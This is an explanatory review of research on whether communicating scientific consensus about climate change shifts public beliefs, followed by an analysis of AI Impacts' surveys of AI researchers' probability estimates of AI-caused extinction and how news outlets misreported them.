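Under Bayesian updating, a listener compares how likely the reported agreement would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. Suppose two people each start out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that humans are warming the planet. The first trusts climate scientists, and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that they would agree this strongly if the claim were true and a 10 percent chance if it were false. When she hears that they do agree, she should raise her estimate from 50 to 90 percent. The second thinks scientists need to agree to keep their funding, so he puts the chances at 90 and 80 percent. He should move only from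 50 to 53 percent. A third person who found such unanimity suspicious could reasonably become less convinced.

Bayesian updating therefore makes no single prediction for conservatives. If they trust scientists about as much as liberals do but have heard less about the consensus, they should update more than liberals, and if they trust scientists less, they should update less.

In identity-protective reasoning, people look for reasons to reject a claim associated with the other side because accepting it can lower their standing in their own group. Kahan's version, which he calls cultural cognition, predicts that publicising the consensus will deepen the political divide, because each side will interpret the message to suit its values.

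Evidence for the strong form of this prediction is weak. In the 2019 replication, conservatives began with a lower average estimate of the consensus than liberals (62 percent against 76) and raised it by more. The team found no sign that the message drove conservatives away from the scientists' position on any question. In 2016, Cook and Lewandowsky had reported such a backfire among Americans with strong free-market views, but a larger American experiment by Cook and colleagues did not reproduce it. Kahan also cited a study by Bolsen and Druckman that found a backfire among politically sophisticated Republicans. Van der Linden and colleagues replied that every partisan group in that study had raised its estimate of the consensus.

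Both descriptions of that study can be right, because accepting that scientists agree is different from agreeing with them. Van der Linden and colleagues suggested in 2019 that the first is easier because it doesn't threaten anyone's identity. Their results partly fit this. Conservatives' perception of the consensus shifted more, but their own beliefs, worry and support did not shift detectably more, apart from small indirect effects estimated from the model. Kahan found the same for Republicans in the 2015 data.

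A milder form of identity-protective reasoning would explain this pattern, since people could accept the consensus figure and still resist what it implies. Bayesian updating by people who doubt the scientists' motives would also explain it. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to measure what listeners think of the scientists, as well as perceived consensus and belief.

### What a percentage conveys about the scientists

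Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, ran a survey experiment in which 2,545 Americans imagined that 50, 75, 90, 97 or 99 percent of climate scientists agreed that humans are changing the climate. At each level, participants rated how likely the claim was to be true. They also rated the skill (ability to find out the truth) and bias (taking a position regardless of the evidence) of scientists on each side.

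Among the 847 people in the control group, who read nothing else about the scientists, each extra point of consensus raised belief by an average of 0.24 points. It also raised the perceived skill of the scientists who agreed by 0.15 points and their perceived bias by 0.11. Both ratings can reasonably rise together, because strong agreement might come from skill at finding the truth or from a shared bias.

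In a mediation analysis, these impressions of the scientists accounted for 45 percent of the effect of consensus on belief, mostly through perceived skill. If that is right, the gateway belief model leaves out an important part of how the message works. But the figure was 40 percent in a second sample and only 9 percent in a third, so the size of this indirect effect is very uncertain. The estimates also share a familiar weakness, since nobody randomly assigned people's opinions of the scientists in this part of the analysis.

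Contrary to expectation, belief tended to fall as consensus rose for about a quarter of the control group. When the imagined figure went from 97 to 99 percent, 54 percent of them lowered their belief. Random variation in the ratings could explain much of this, because a two-point increase in consensus should barely change anyone's mind. But random variation alone would not normally push the share above half, so some people may have found 99 percent too high to be credible.

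Orchinik and colleagues found that Democrats and Republicans responded to rising consensus in broadly similar ways, although they started from very different beliefs and Republicans thought better of the dissenting scientists. Changes in how people rated the scientists explained 12 percent of the variation in their responses, while party, age, education and the other background measures explained 7 percent. This favours Bayesian updating over a simple partisan reflex, but most of the variation remained unexplained. Participants also judged hypothetical levels of consensus, which might feel less threatening than being told that the real level is 97 percent.

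The rest of the sample read one of two short texts before answering. With the stated level of consensus held constant, a text about the long history and foundations of climate science raised belief in human-caused climate change by 2.4 points on a 100-point scale. It also led people to see the scientists who agreed as more skilled. A text about how scientific institutions limit bias had a less certain effect on belief, with a 73 percent probability that it was positive. The history text's effect is small, but it is evidence that people's views of the scientists can be changed along with their beliefs about the climate. This evidence is firmer than the 45 percent figure because participants were randomly assigned.

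## How much consensus messages change, in experiments and outside them

Supporters and critics of the gateway belief model can each cite experiments that support their view. A meta-analysis reduces that problem by combining many experiments and giving more weight to the more precise ones. In two meta-analyses with fairly similar results, reading a consensus message moderately changed what people thought scientists believed and slightly changed what they believed themselves.

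### The pooled experiments

*Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science* combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. A single message raised perceived consensus by *g* = 0.55 and belief in the corresponding facts by 0.12. For climate change alone, the figures were 0.56 and 0.12.

The effect on perceived consensus varied so much between experiments that a new one could plausibly find anything from −0.22 to 1.32. In five experiments, researchers excluded people who failed a check on the message, which may have inflated the results. Leaving those five out lowers the average from 0.55 to 0.44. The effect was also smaller in experiments whose researchers had registered their plans in advance (0.36, compared with 0.60 for the rest). For beliefs, the corresponding figures were 0.08 and 0.13. Neither difference was statistically significant,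 but both are in the direction one would expect if some researchers had chosen the analysis that gave the strongest result.

The second meta-analysis covered every kind of climate message, but only in American experiments. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, found 20 samples that tested consensus messages. These messages had an average effect of 0.09 on climate attitudes, which included beliefs, worry, perceived risk and support for policy. The average for all messages that aimed to increase concern or belief was about the same, at 0.08.

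Messages shifted support for policy much less than belief. Across all types of message, the average effect was 0.12 on the belief that climate change is happening and 0.01 on policy support. The second figure isn't a direct estimate for consensus messages, but it gives little reason to expect them to increase policy support much. *A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025) does conclude that highlighting the consensus increases support for public action. To the extent that this increase comes through changes in beliefs and worry, it depends on the part of the model with the weakest causal evidence.

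### Whether conservatives react badly

Some researchers worry that consensus messages cause reactance, in which people may become irritated and argue back when someone tries to persuade them. In a 2019 experiment by Ma and colleagues, Republican and independent climate sceptics reported more reactance after reading a consensus message, and this was associated with lower support for policy. Van der Linden and colleagues disputed that the messages cause reactance, although they also found that conservatives saw the messages as more manipulative than liberals did.

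*Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives* (Rode, Dent and Ditto, 2022) reexamined the 20 American samples, which had 19,200 participants, to test whether any such irritation changes people's views. The estimated effect of consensus messages was 0.11 for liberals, 0.08 for moderates and 0.06 for conservatives. The difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant, either for consensus messages or for other kinds of climate message.

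With only 20 samples, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference between the groups. It is better evidence against a backfire among conservatives. The 95 percent confidence interval for the average effect on them runs from −0.003 to 0.13, so a negative average effect is unlikely. Some individuals may still move away from the scientists' position while others move towards it.

### The 27-country test

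Nearly all of these experiments took place in the United States or other rich, English-speaking countries. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* used the same design on six continents in the summer of 2023, with 10,527 participants. They first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and what percentage agree that it is a crisis. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three statements:

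- The classic message was that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening.
- The updated message added that 88 percent agree that climate change constitutes a crisis.
- The control message was that 97 percent of dentists recommend brushing your teeth twice a day.

Everyone then read about a science fiction film, gave the two estimates again, and rated their own views on seven-point scales. The table shows how each climate message compared with the control. A Bayes factor indicates how many times better the data fit an effect than no effect, so a value below 1 favours no effect.

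| Outcome | Classic message (*d*) | Bayes factor, classic | Updated message (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived consensus | 0.47 | Over a trillion | 0.47 |
| Climate change is happening | 0.06 | 26 | 0.07 |
| Humans cause it | 0.10 | 468 | 0.09 |
| It is a crisis | 0.06 | 36 | 0.04 |
| Worry | 0.05 | 5 | 0.04 |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 |

The evidence on support only slightly favors no effect. The 95 percent confidence interval for the classic message runs from −0.03 to 0.08, so it could have had a very small effect on support, but probably not one as large as its effect on belief in human causation. The measure of support was also a single question about whether society should do more or less to reduce climate change, and someone could answer "much more" and still oppose a carbon tax.

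Telling people that scientists call climate change a crisis raised their estimate of how many do (*d* = 0.23) and made them more confident in their estimates. But compared with the classic message, it did not make them more likely to see climate change as a crisis themselves, worry about it or support action. One likely reason is that participants already put agreement on a crisis at 84 percent on average, which left little to correct. The researchers also suggest that 88 percent may sound less convincing than 97 because it makes disagreement among scientists more visible.

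### What these effects amount to

The published margin of error implies that participants' first estimates of the consensus had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If their later estimates were about as spread out, the effect of 0.47 on perceived consensus is a rise of roughly 8 points, or about two thirds of the 12-point consensus gap that the test had found. Estimates can rise further in samples that start lower. In Kerr and Wilson's experiment with New Zealand students, the average estimate rose from about 79 to 92 percent.

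The effects on personal views are much smaller. Suppose that answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An effect of 0.10, the largest in the table on any personal belief, is then 0.15 points. This is equivalent to about one person in seven moving up by one point while nobody else changes their answer. The estimated effect on support is equivalent to about one person in 33 moving up by one point.

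After reading a consensus message, people might just repeat its number or give the answer they think the researchers want. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reanalyses data from the 27-country test and the large American replication of 2019, and argues that neither explanation accounts for the correction. The changes in personal beliefs are some evidence that people were not only repeating the number, because the message contained no number to copy into those answers. They are weaker evidence that people were not trying to please the researchers.

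Changing the format of consensus messages might help. Harris, Sildmäe and colleagues (2018), in *The potential power of experience in communications of expert consensus levels*, started from research on gambling, which found that people who read about a small chance tend to give it too much weight. Readers of the 97 percent message may likewise give too much weight to the other 3 percent. The team therefore showed some participants ten sets of ten silhouettes, with each silhouette representing an imaginary expert who agreed or disagreed. This worked better than a description in only one of their two experiments.

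### Who responded, and who took part

In the 27-country test, the message raised perceived consensus most among people who had not heard it before and people whose first estimates were low. It also worked better among people who distrusted climate scientists, and probably among those on the political right.

These groups' estimates rose more mainly because they started lower. If a left-leaning and a right-leaning participant both started at 75 percent, the left-leaning one would probably have raised their estimate by more. The researchers describe consensus messaging as non-polarizing, and their evidence supports that for perceived consensus. But they compared these groups only on estimates of scientific agreement, so the test doesn't establish that right-leaning participants' own beliefs or policy views changed as much as anyone else's.

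The team recruited mostly unpaid volunteers through social media, mailing lists and personal contacts. The participants were unusually well educated, their average age was 34, and 82 percent lived in urban areas. Nine were from Lebanon. The American participants' initial estimates averaged 88.5 percent, so they were hardly typical of the country.

Such well-informed samples probably make the message look weaker than it would be elsewhere. The procedure makes it look stronger, because the researchers asked for an estimate before revealing the answer, a technique they acknowledge makes the message more effective.

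### Against other climate messages

In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues published a larger comparison, which tested 11 short interventions on more than 59,000 people in 63 countries. Consensus messages were not the most effective intervention for any of the four outcomes. Making climate change feel close to home strengthened belief the most, by 2.3 percent. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, by 2.6 percent, and frightening or upsetting information produced the largest increase in people's willingness to share a climate message online. None of the 11 interventions got people to put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees.

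The winners therefore also led by small margins on belief and policy. Vlasceanu and Doell also worked with van Stekelenburg, Bleize and colleagues on *Communicating consensus among climate scientists increases estimates of consensus*, which reports that consensus messages raised both perceived consensus and belief in human-caused climate change across the globe. A message can have both effects without standing out from the alternatives.

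### How long the effects last

Most experiments measure the effect within minutes of the message. According to the 27-country paper, earlier studies still detected a change in perceived consensus days and weeks later. Repeated messages should have diminishing returns, according to the same paper, because people become familiar with the figure and have less misperception left to correct. This evidence covers only perceived consensus, and only over weeks, whereas climate policy develops over years.

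The best evidence that consensus messages can have a lasting effect outside online surveys comes from research on COVID-19 vaccination. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* describes a large field study in the Czech Republic, in which researchers told people how widely doctors trusted the vaccines. Vaccination rose by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for months. But the result may not apply to climate policy. Getting a free vaccine is a personal decision on which doctors have directly relevant expertise, whereas support for a climate policy also depends on who pays for it and what people think government should do.

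### Misinformation and advance warnings

Outside an experiment, people who hear that 97 percent of scientists agree may also hear misinformation claiming that thousands of scientists disagree. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017) tested the effects of both messages, separately and together, in an experiment with 2,167 Americans. The consensus message alone raised perceived consensus by about 20 points, and misinformation alone lowered it by 9. When people saw the consensus message and then the misinformation, the gain disappeared.

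A later paper on the "gateway misbelief" model examined steps further along the chain. Logemann, Rode and colleagues reanalysed two American experiments, which *New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes in detail. The misinformation used in the experiments included a petition suggesting that thousands of scientists rejected human-caused climate change.

In the first experiment, 207 people saw a consensus message, and some of them then saw misinformation. The misinformation lowered their estimates of the consensus and, to a lesser extent, their belief that climate change is happening, but it did not lower every other belief the researchers measured. The second experiment compared misinformation with a neutral task among 755 people. In this experiment, misinformation also reduced worry, support for action and belief that humans are causing climate change. The participants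 were mostly liberal and well educated, so the effect was not confined to people who already doubted the science.

The second experiment is more informative about policy support because it used random assignment to test the effect on support directly. The links between the beliefs have the same weakness as in the original model. Both samples were unrepresentative, and both experiments used only misinformation about the consensus itself.

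Belief in climate change may be easier to weaken than to strengthen. In the 2021 meta-analysis by Rode and colleagues, messages designed to create doubt had an average effect of −0.29 on attitudes, more than three times as large as the effect of messages that promoted belief. But only 14 studies tested such messages. Perceived consensus doesn't show the same imbalance. In Kerr and Wilson's study, students who read that relatively few scientists agreed lowered their estimates of the consensus by about 12 points, almost exactly as much as others raised theirs after the opposite message.

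One defence is to warn people before they see the misinformation, which psychologists call inoculation. In the 2017 experiment, a general warning that politically motivated groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the consensus message's effect. A warning that also explained what was wrong with the petition preserved about two thirds.

Warnings can also work without mentioning the claim people are about to see. Cook and colleagues, in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, explained a misleading technique and then showed participants misinformation that used it. In both experiments, the warning cancelled the misinformation's effect on perceived consensus. In the second, it also stopped the misinformation from further polarizing liberals and conservatives, partly because conservatives responded more strongly to the warning.

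*Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* tested how long the protection lasts by showing people the misleading petition immediately, about 10 days, or about 30 days after a written warning. The authors expected the effect to be gone after 30 days, but found that written warnings could still work after a month and a reminder helped. This is encouraging for campaigners, although people who follow the news may see misinformation many times in a month and the warning only once.

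### American opinion since 2008

Yale and George Mason universities have asked Americans about scientific agreement since November 2008, when 47 percent said that most scientists think global warming is happening. The figure fell to 34 percent in January 2010, rose to 58 percent by 2020, and was 54 percent in April 2026, 7 points higher than in the first survey.

Fewer people know how strong the agreement is. In 2016, about one in ten Americans knew that more than 90 percent of climate scientists accept human-caused warming. The share rose to about one in five by 2020, according to figures quoted by Rode and colleagues, and was about the same in 2023. The rise is consistent with the publicity that the 97 percent figure received in those years, but a decade after the 2013 paper, about four in five Americans still did not know how strong the agreement was.

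Belief in global warming has moved in a similar way. The share of Americans who thought it was happening fell from 71 percent in 2008 to 57 percent in January 2010, and was 73 percent in 2020. The increase to 2020 is therefore 16 points measured from 2010, but 2 points measured from 2008.

Kahan argued in 2015 that the laboratory results must not apply to the real world. As Harris and colleagues summarise his argument, six studies had reported high levels of scientific consensus between 2003 and 2013, yet the public had not become more likely to accept human-caused climate change. The choice of dates matters here, as Harris and colleagues note that belief has risen since 2010 and that the start of the rise is visible in Kahan's own graph.

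Neither the flat decade nor the later rise shows what effect the messages had, because there was no comparable group of Americans without them and nobody recorded who heard them or how often. Doran and Zimmerman published their 97 percent figure in January 2009, and perceived consensus then fell by 13 points in a year. It would be unreasonable to blame their survey, because the same period included a deep recession and a controversy over emails stolen from climate scientists. Belief may also have influenced perceived consensus, as it seemed to in the 2015 panel.

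The expected effect is also too small to see in a poll. In 2020, 62 percent of Americans thought humans were causing global warming. If everyone read a consensus message and it had a lasting effect of 0.10, that share would rise to about 66 percent. If only a third of the country read it, the share would rise by a little over one point, well within the usual three-point margin of error for a national survey. A four-point rise would still mean about ten million more adults held this view, so it might be worth having even if no poll could isolate the effect, but nobody has shown that a campaign achieves it.

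### Opinion and policy

Political differences are much larger than any of these effects. In a 2020 poll quoted by Rode and colleagues, 83 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 22 percent of Republicans said global warming should be a high priority for the president and Congress.

Policy can also move against public opinion. In 2009 the US Environmental Protection Agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding became the legal basis for limiting vehicle emissions and for much other federal climate regulation. The Trump administration proposed withdrawing the finding in July 2025 and did so in February 2026, when it also repealed greenhouse-gas standards for vehicles. Health and environmental groups have challenged the decision in court.

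Few Americans had asked for the withdrawal. Even among people who voted for Trump in 2016, 62 percent supported regulating the pollutants that cause global warming, according to a 2017 survey that Rode and colleagues cite. In its proposal, the EPA questioned the science, but it also argued that the Clean Air Act never gave it power to regulate these emissions. Even unanimous agreement among climate scientists about the cause of warming would not settle that legal question, so the withdrawal does not show that consensus messages failed.

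### Whether counting agreement diverts debate

Warren Pearce, Mike Hulme and colleagues, who study the relationship between climate science and society, argued in *Beyond Counting Climate Consensus* (2017) that measuring and communicating the consensus is a distraction. They wrote that "humans cause global warming" is a minimal claim, and that repeatedly proving scientists accept it draws attention from harder questions about values, policy and public engagement. They also argued that this approach assumes political agreement will follow once people accept the science. They wanted experts to help with matters that are in dispute, such as which policies to choose.

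Much of the evidence fits their argument. Consensus messages barely change support for climate action, and scientists who agree about the cause of warming differ widely on how warm the planet will get. Accepting the 97 percent figure also doesn't help someone choose between a carbon tax, nuclear power and more spending on flood defences.

Cook answered that the consensus gap itself obstructs the debate these critics want. Opponents of climate policy have spent decades persuading the public that scientists disagree, and people who believe that have a reason to postpone any decision. On this view, communicating the consensus helps people start discussing policy without trying to settle which policy is right. Luntz's memo is good evidence that at least one strategist thought the gap was useful.

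*The consensus on consensus messaging* (Cook, 2019) lists studies of consensus messaging and marks whether each supported the gateway belief model or the effectiveness of consensus messages. By January 2020 the list had 37 studies, of which Cook counted 32 as supportive, three as neutral and two as opposed. The tally is a weak answer to Pearce and Hulme because it ignores the size of the effects. Twelve of the studies were purely correlational, and van der Linden was an author of nine of the 32 supportive ones. Cook also counted one of his own experiments as supportive because the message raised acceptance overall, although it widened the political divide among Americans.

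The critics needed to show that consensus messages displace something better. A sentence about scientific agreement takes up little space, and an article can include one and still discuss carbon taxes. Some displacement is plausible because campaigns and newspapers have limited space, but neither side measured it. Researchers could measure it by randomly assigning people to read about the consensus, about rival policies or about neither, then having them discuss climate change and recording how much of the conversation was about what to do.

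## The large surveys of AI researchers on extinction risk

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, each respondent gives a probability that advanced AI will cause an extinction-level outcome, whereas the climate figures are all shares of papers or of people. AI Impacts ran these surveys, called the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), in 2016, 2022, 2023 and December 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the group, explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, mostly using the 2023 round.

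### Who gets an invitation

For the 2023 survey, the team looked for the contact details of everyone who had published at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in one leading journal (JMLR). In 2022 they had invited authors from only NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 invitation went to about 20,000 people and described the topic as "the future of AI progress", without mentioning risk. The team paid participants around $50 and sent many reminders. In total, 2,778 people answered at least some questions, a response rate of 15 percent.

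Inviting every author avoids having anyone at AI Impacts decide who counts as an expert. But a paper at one of these conferences shows skill in machine learning, which may not help much in judging what AI will do to the world. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the list of conferences left out the main ones on AI and ethics. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article on the fourth survey, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies, who build the most advanced systems, are probably underrepresented too, because those companies now publish less at these conferences.

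### What the questions ask

Every respondent gets two kinds of question about very bad outcomes. In one, they estimate the probability of each of five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

The other kind has three versions, and AI Impacts assigns each person one of them at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on" and name the same outcome, "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause or the deadline:

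- The general version asks about "future AI advances causing" that outcome.
- The control version asks about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing" it.
- The century version repeats the general one and adds "within the next 100 years".

In 2023 about half of the respondents got the general version, and about a quarter got each of the other two. Some critics concluded that few respondents had answered a question about extinction. AI Impacts replied that 95 percent had answered one of the three versions, and 97 percent had answered the question about HLMI. This reply is correct. Random assignment makes each group a representative sample of all respondents, and even a group of about 700 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points.

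A respondent who says 10 percent may be thinking of everyone dying, or of a future in which people survive but no longer control anything important. AI Impacts chose broad wording to cover anything that would effectively end humanity. It acknowledges that respondents may have put only a small part of their probability on literal extinction, since some wrote in comments that they had other disasters in mind.

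### Results from 2016 to 2024

The table gives the median answers from the first three rounds. A dash means AI Impacts did not report that version for that year.

| Round | Respondents | HLMI has an "extremely bad" effect | General version | Control version | Century version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 5% | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 738 | 5% | 5% | 10% | – |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 5% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

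*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the first round, also gave the medians for the other four effects of HLMI: 20 percent for "extremely good", 25 for "on balance good", 20 for neutral and 10 for "on balance bad". With the 5 percent for "extremely bad", these add up to only 80 percent because each median was taken separately, and the person who gave the middle answer can differ from one item to the next.

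The control version's higher median is odd, because losing control of AI systems is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Naming a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. Different people answered each version, so no individual respondent contradicted themselves, but as a group they were inconsistent in both years.

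AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The team had emailed 19,874 addresses belonging to people who had published at the six venues in 2023, according to Portfolio. About 10 percent (2,052 people) replied, and 1,580 remained after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

On the general version, the median was 10 percent, up from 5, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 1,489 people answered, and their mean was 18.2 percent. Of these, 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance and 26 percent gave at least a 25 percent chance. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports a median of 10 percent, with a quarter of researchers at 1 percent or less and a quarter at 25 percent or more. He concluded that the field can't agree on anything.

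The doubling of the median overstates how much researchers' estimates of the risk rose. The mean on the general version rose by only about two points, from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The median moved so much because people tend to answer in round numbers. If 49 percent of respondents say 10 percent or more and most of the others say 5 or less, the median is 5, and it jumps to 10 once another 2 percent of respondents raise their answers to 10. The share who gave at least 10 percent was already between 38 and 51 percent in 2023, depending on the question.

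Some of the change may also come from differences in who answered. AI Impacts surveys a new set of authors each time, and the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent between the two rounds. The answers were more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them, so they don't cover researchers' reactions to events in 2026.

Researchers who see a serious risk don't necessarily want to slow down. When the fourth survey asked what speed of AI development over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic, 34 percent chose faster than at present, 34 percent chose slower, and 29 percent chose the current speed. Respondents agreed more about research, with 72 percent wanting more work on AI safety.

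The researchers also worried more often about misinformation than about extinction. Asked about the next 30 years, 83 percent thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 percent thought the same of a powerful AI with badly set goals.

### One result in four sentences

Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Each sentence in the table below summarizes that round accurately, but a reader who saw only one could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The first two sentences use answers to the general version of the question. For that version, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent among 1,321 people.

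| Sentence | What a reader may conclude | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| "The median researcher put the chance of extinction or a similar outcome at 5 percent." | Researchers agree that the chance is about 5 percent. | Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. |
| "On average, researchers put the chance at 16 percent." | A typical researcher thinks the chance is about one in six. | At least half said 5 percent or less, and a minority with high answers raised the mean. |
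| "Between 38 and 51 percent of researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance." | Nearly half of researchers expect a catastrophe. | Someone who says 10 percent thinks that a catastrophe probably won't happen. |
| "Sixty-eight percent thought good outcomes were more likely than bad." | Two thirds of researchers aren't worried. | Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome. |

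Many people belong to both of the groups described in the last two sentences. AI Impacts wrote in a summary of the results that "high hopes and dire concerns are usually found together". If nearly half of the 68 percent gave extreme harm at least a 5 percent chance, then about a third of all respondents were optimists who also saw a substantial danger.

A median of 5 percent means that at least half of the respondents put the chance that AI will cause extinction at 5 percent or higher. It does not mean that 5 percent of researchers agree that AI might cause extinction.

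The confusion is especially likely for someone who has heard that 97 percent of climate scientists agree, because that percentage counts people. A reader who takes the 5 percent the same way will think that 95 percent of AI researchers reject the risk, which the survey did not find. Getting a share of people from the AI survey requires choosing a threshold probability. More than half of respondents gave extinction at least a 5 percent chance, and between 38 and 51 percent gave it at least a 10 percent chance. The share who think extinction is more likely than not would be lower still.

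Several reports of the survey were wrong or unclear:

- IFLScience called the 5 percent a mean, although the mean was more than three times as high.
- Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* reported a 5 percent chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". That is closest to the control version, for which the median was 10 percent, and it leaves out the outcomes short of extinction.
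- *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, reports that roughly 40 percent of respondents gave *more* than a 10 percent chance. The published shares are for people who gave *at least* 10 percent, and with so many round answers the difference could be large.

The last of these also states that "10% answered 2026" when AI Impacts asked when AI would exceed human performance. This looks like another confusion of probabilities with shares of respondents, because AI Impacts reports the year by which its combined forecast reaches a 10 percent chance. TIME did better, reporting that a majority of respondents thought there was at least a 5 percent chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome.

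### Whether the questions presuppose the risk

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined a 2023 survey invitation after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argued that almost any result on those questions could support an alarming conclusion.

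He is right about the question on the long-run effects of HLMI. Someone who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5 percent chance that it would then be extremely bad, puts the overall chance of that outcome at only 1 percent. But the three direct versions aren't conditional on HLMI. A respondent who thinks HLMI is impossible can answer zero, and the medians were still 5 or 10 percent.

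Dietterich's broader complaint is harder to dismiss. Naming extinction in a question may make it seem more likely than it would to someone thinking about AI in general, and all four questions name it. AI Impacts points out that half of the respondents first answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality. This is a good reply to the charge that the survey is only about extinction, but it doesn't show how much naming the outcome raises the estimate.

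Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it asked people to speculate about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Adding a mechanism might not have made the answers more reliable, though, since the control version included one and got a higher median than the general version.

Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts has received funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a possible threat to human survival. Grace replied that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so the team has little reason to please anyone. She also said that she had written one of the best articles on the arguments against expecting AI to drive humanity extinct. The funding is a good reason to check the survey questions carefully, which anyone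 can do because AI Impacts has published them.

### The people who didn't answer

If half of the 15 percent who responded in 2023 gave extinction at least a 5 percent chance, the share of everyone invited who would do so could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent. People who worry about AI might well be more willing to answer. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that unconcerned researchers may not have opened the survey.

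AI Impacts replies that the invitation did not mention risk and that only the third page of questions mentioned extinction. It adds that about 95 percent of those who answered anything reached the end, so few people can have left in protest after starting. It also argues that the medians would still be 5 percent even if the 5 percent who dropped out and the 5 percent who skipped the later extinction question were exactly the least worried.

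The best evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety don't explain the median of 5 percent is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median. Only 10.3 percent of respondents said they had thought about these effects "a great deal", the top level. Someone who has hardly thought about the issue is unlikely to have spent a quarter of an hour on a survey because of it.

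This doesn't rule out bias in the other direction. Someone who thinks that predicting the end of humanity is a waste of time has a reason to refuse the survey, as Dietterich did. Grace cites a tiny informal poll in which such people might have made up about 10 percent of the non-respondents, though she doubts that there are so many. If they had all answered zero, and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, a share of 51 percent giving at least a 10 percent chance would fall to about 47 percent. That is enough to move a median from 10 percent to 5 percent, but the survey still wouldn't be evidence that researchers see no risk.

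AI Impacts also compared respondents with non-respondents. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and those who did gave a higher median risk, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimate.

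The result was very different among people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on AI and existential risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the general question, asked before the event began, was 50.5 percent. The AI Impacts sample is clearly much less self-selected than that audience.

Mitchell suspected a different bias, that the people who answer are more junior. She had ignored her own invitation because she doesn't usually do extra work for strangers who email her. Comparing opinions about risk would reveal this bias only if junior and senior researchers disagree.

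Respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, which hints at the expertise gradient found among climate scientists. As with the climate surveys, either persuasion or selection could explain such a gradient.

### Whether 5 percent means 5 percent

People are not used to estimating small probabilities, and they may pick a whole number when asked for a percentage. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, some respondents first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those given as percentages.

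Grace doubts that this undermines her survey. A researcher whose real estimate was one in a million could have entered 0 or 1 percent, so it is hard to see why they would choose 5. Many others answered 10 percent or more, and they can hardly all have meant a tiny number. As far as she knows, the effect has also appeared only once.

Her first two points are convincing for the higher answers. But AI Impacts tested its result by changing the cause and the deadline, and every version of the question asked for a percentage. The result held under those changes, but nobody knows whether it would hold if the answer format changed. Asking a random part of the next sample for answers in the form "1 in X" would settle this with little extra work.

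### Two dates for nearly the same event

The survey's forecasts of when AI will match people depend even more on the wording. Some respondents estimated when HLMI would arrive, meaning when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. Since occupations consist of tasks, the second date should be no later than the first.

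| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance that all occupations are automatable | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

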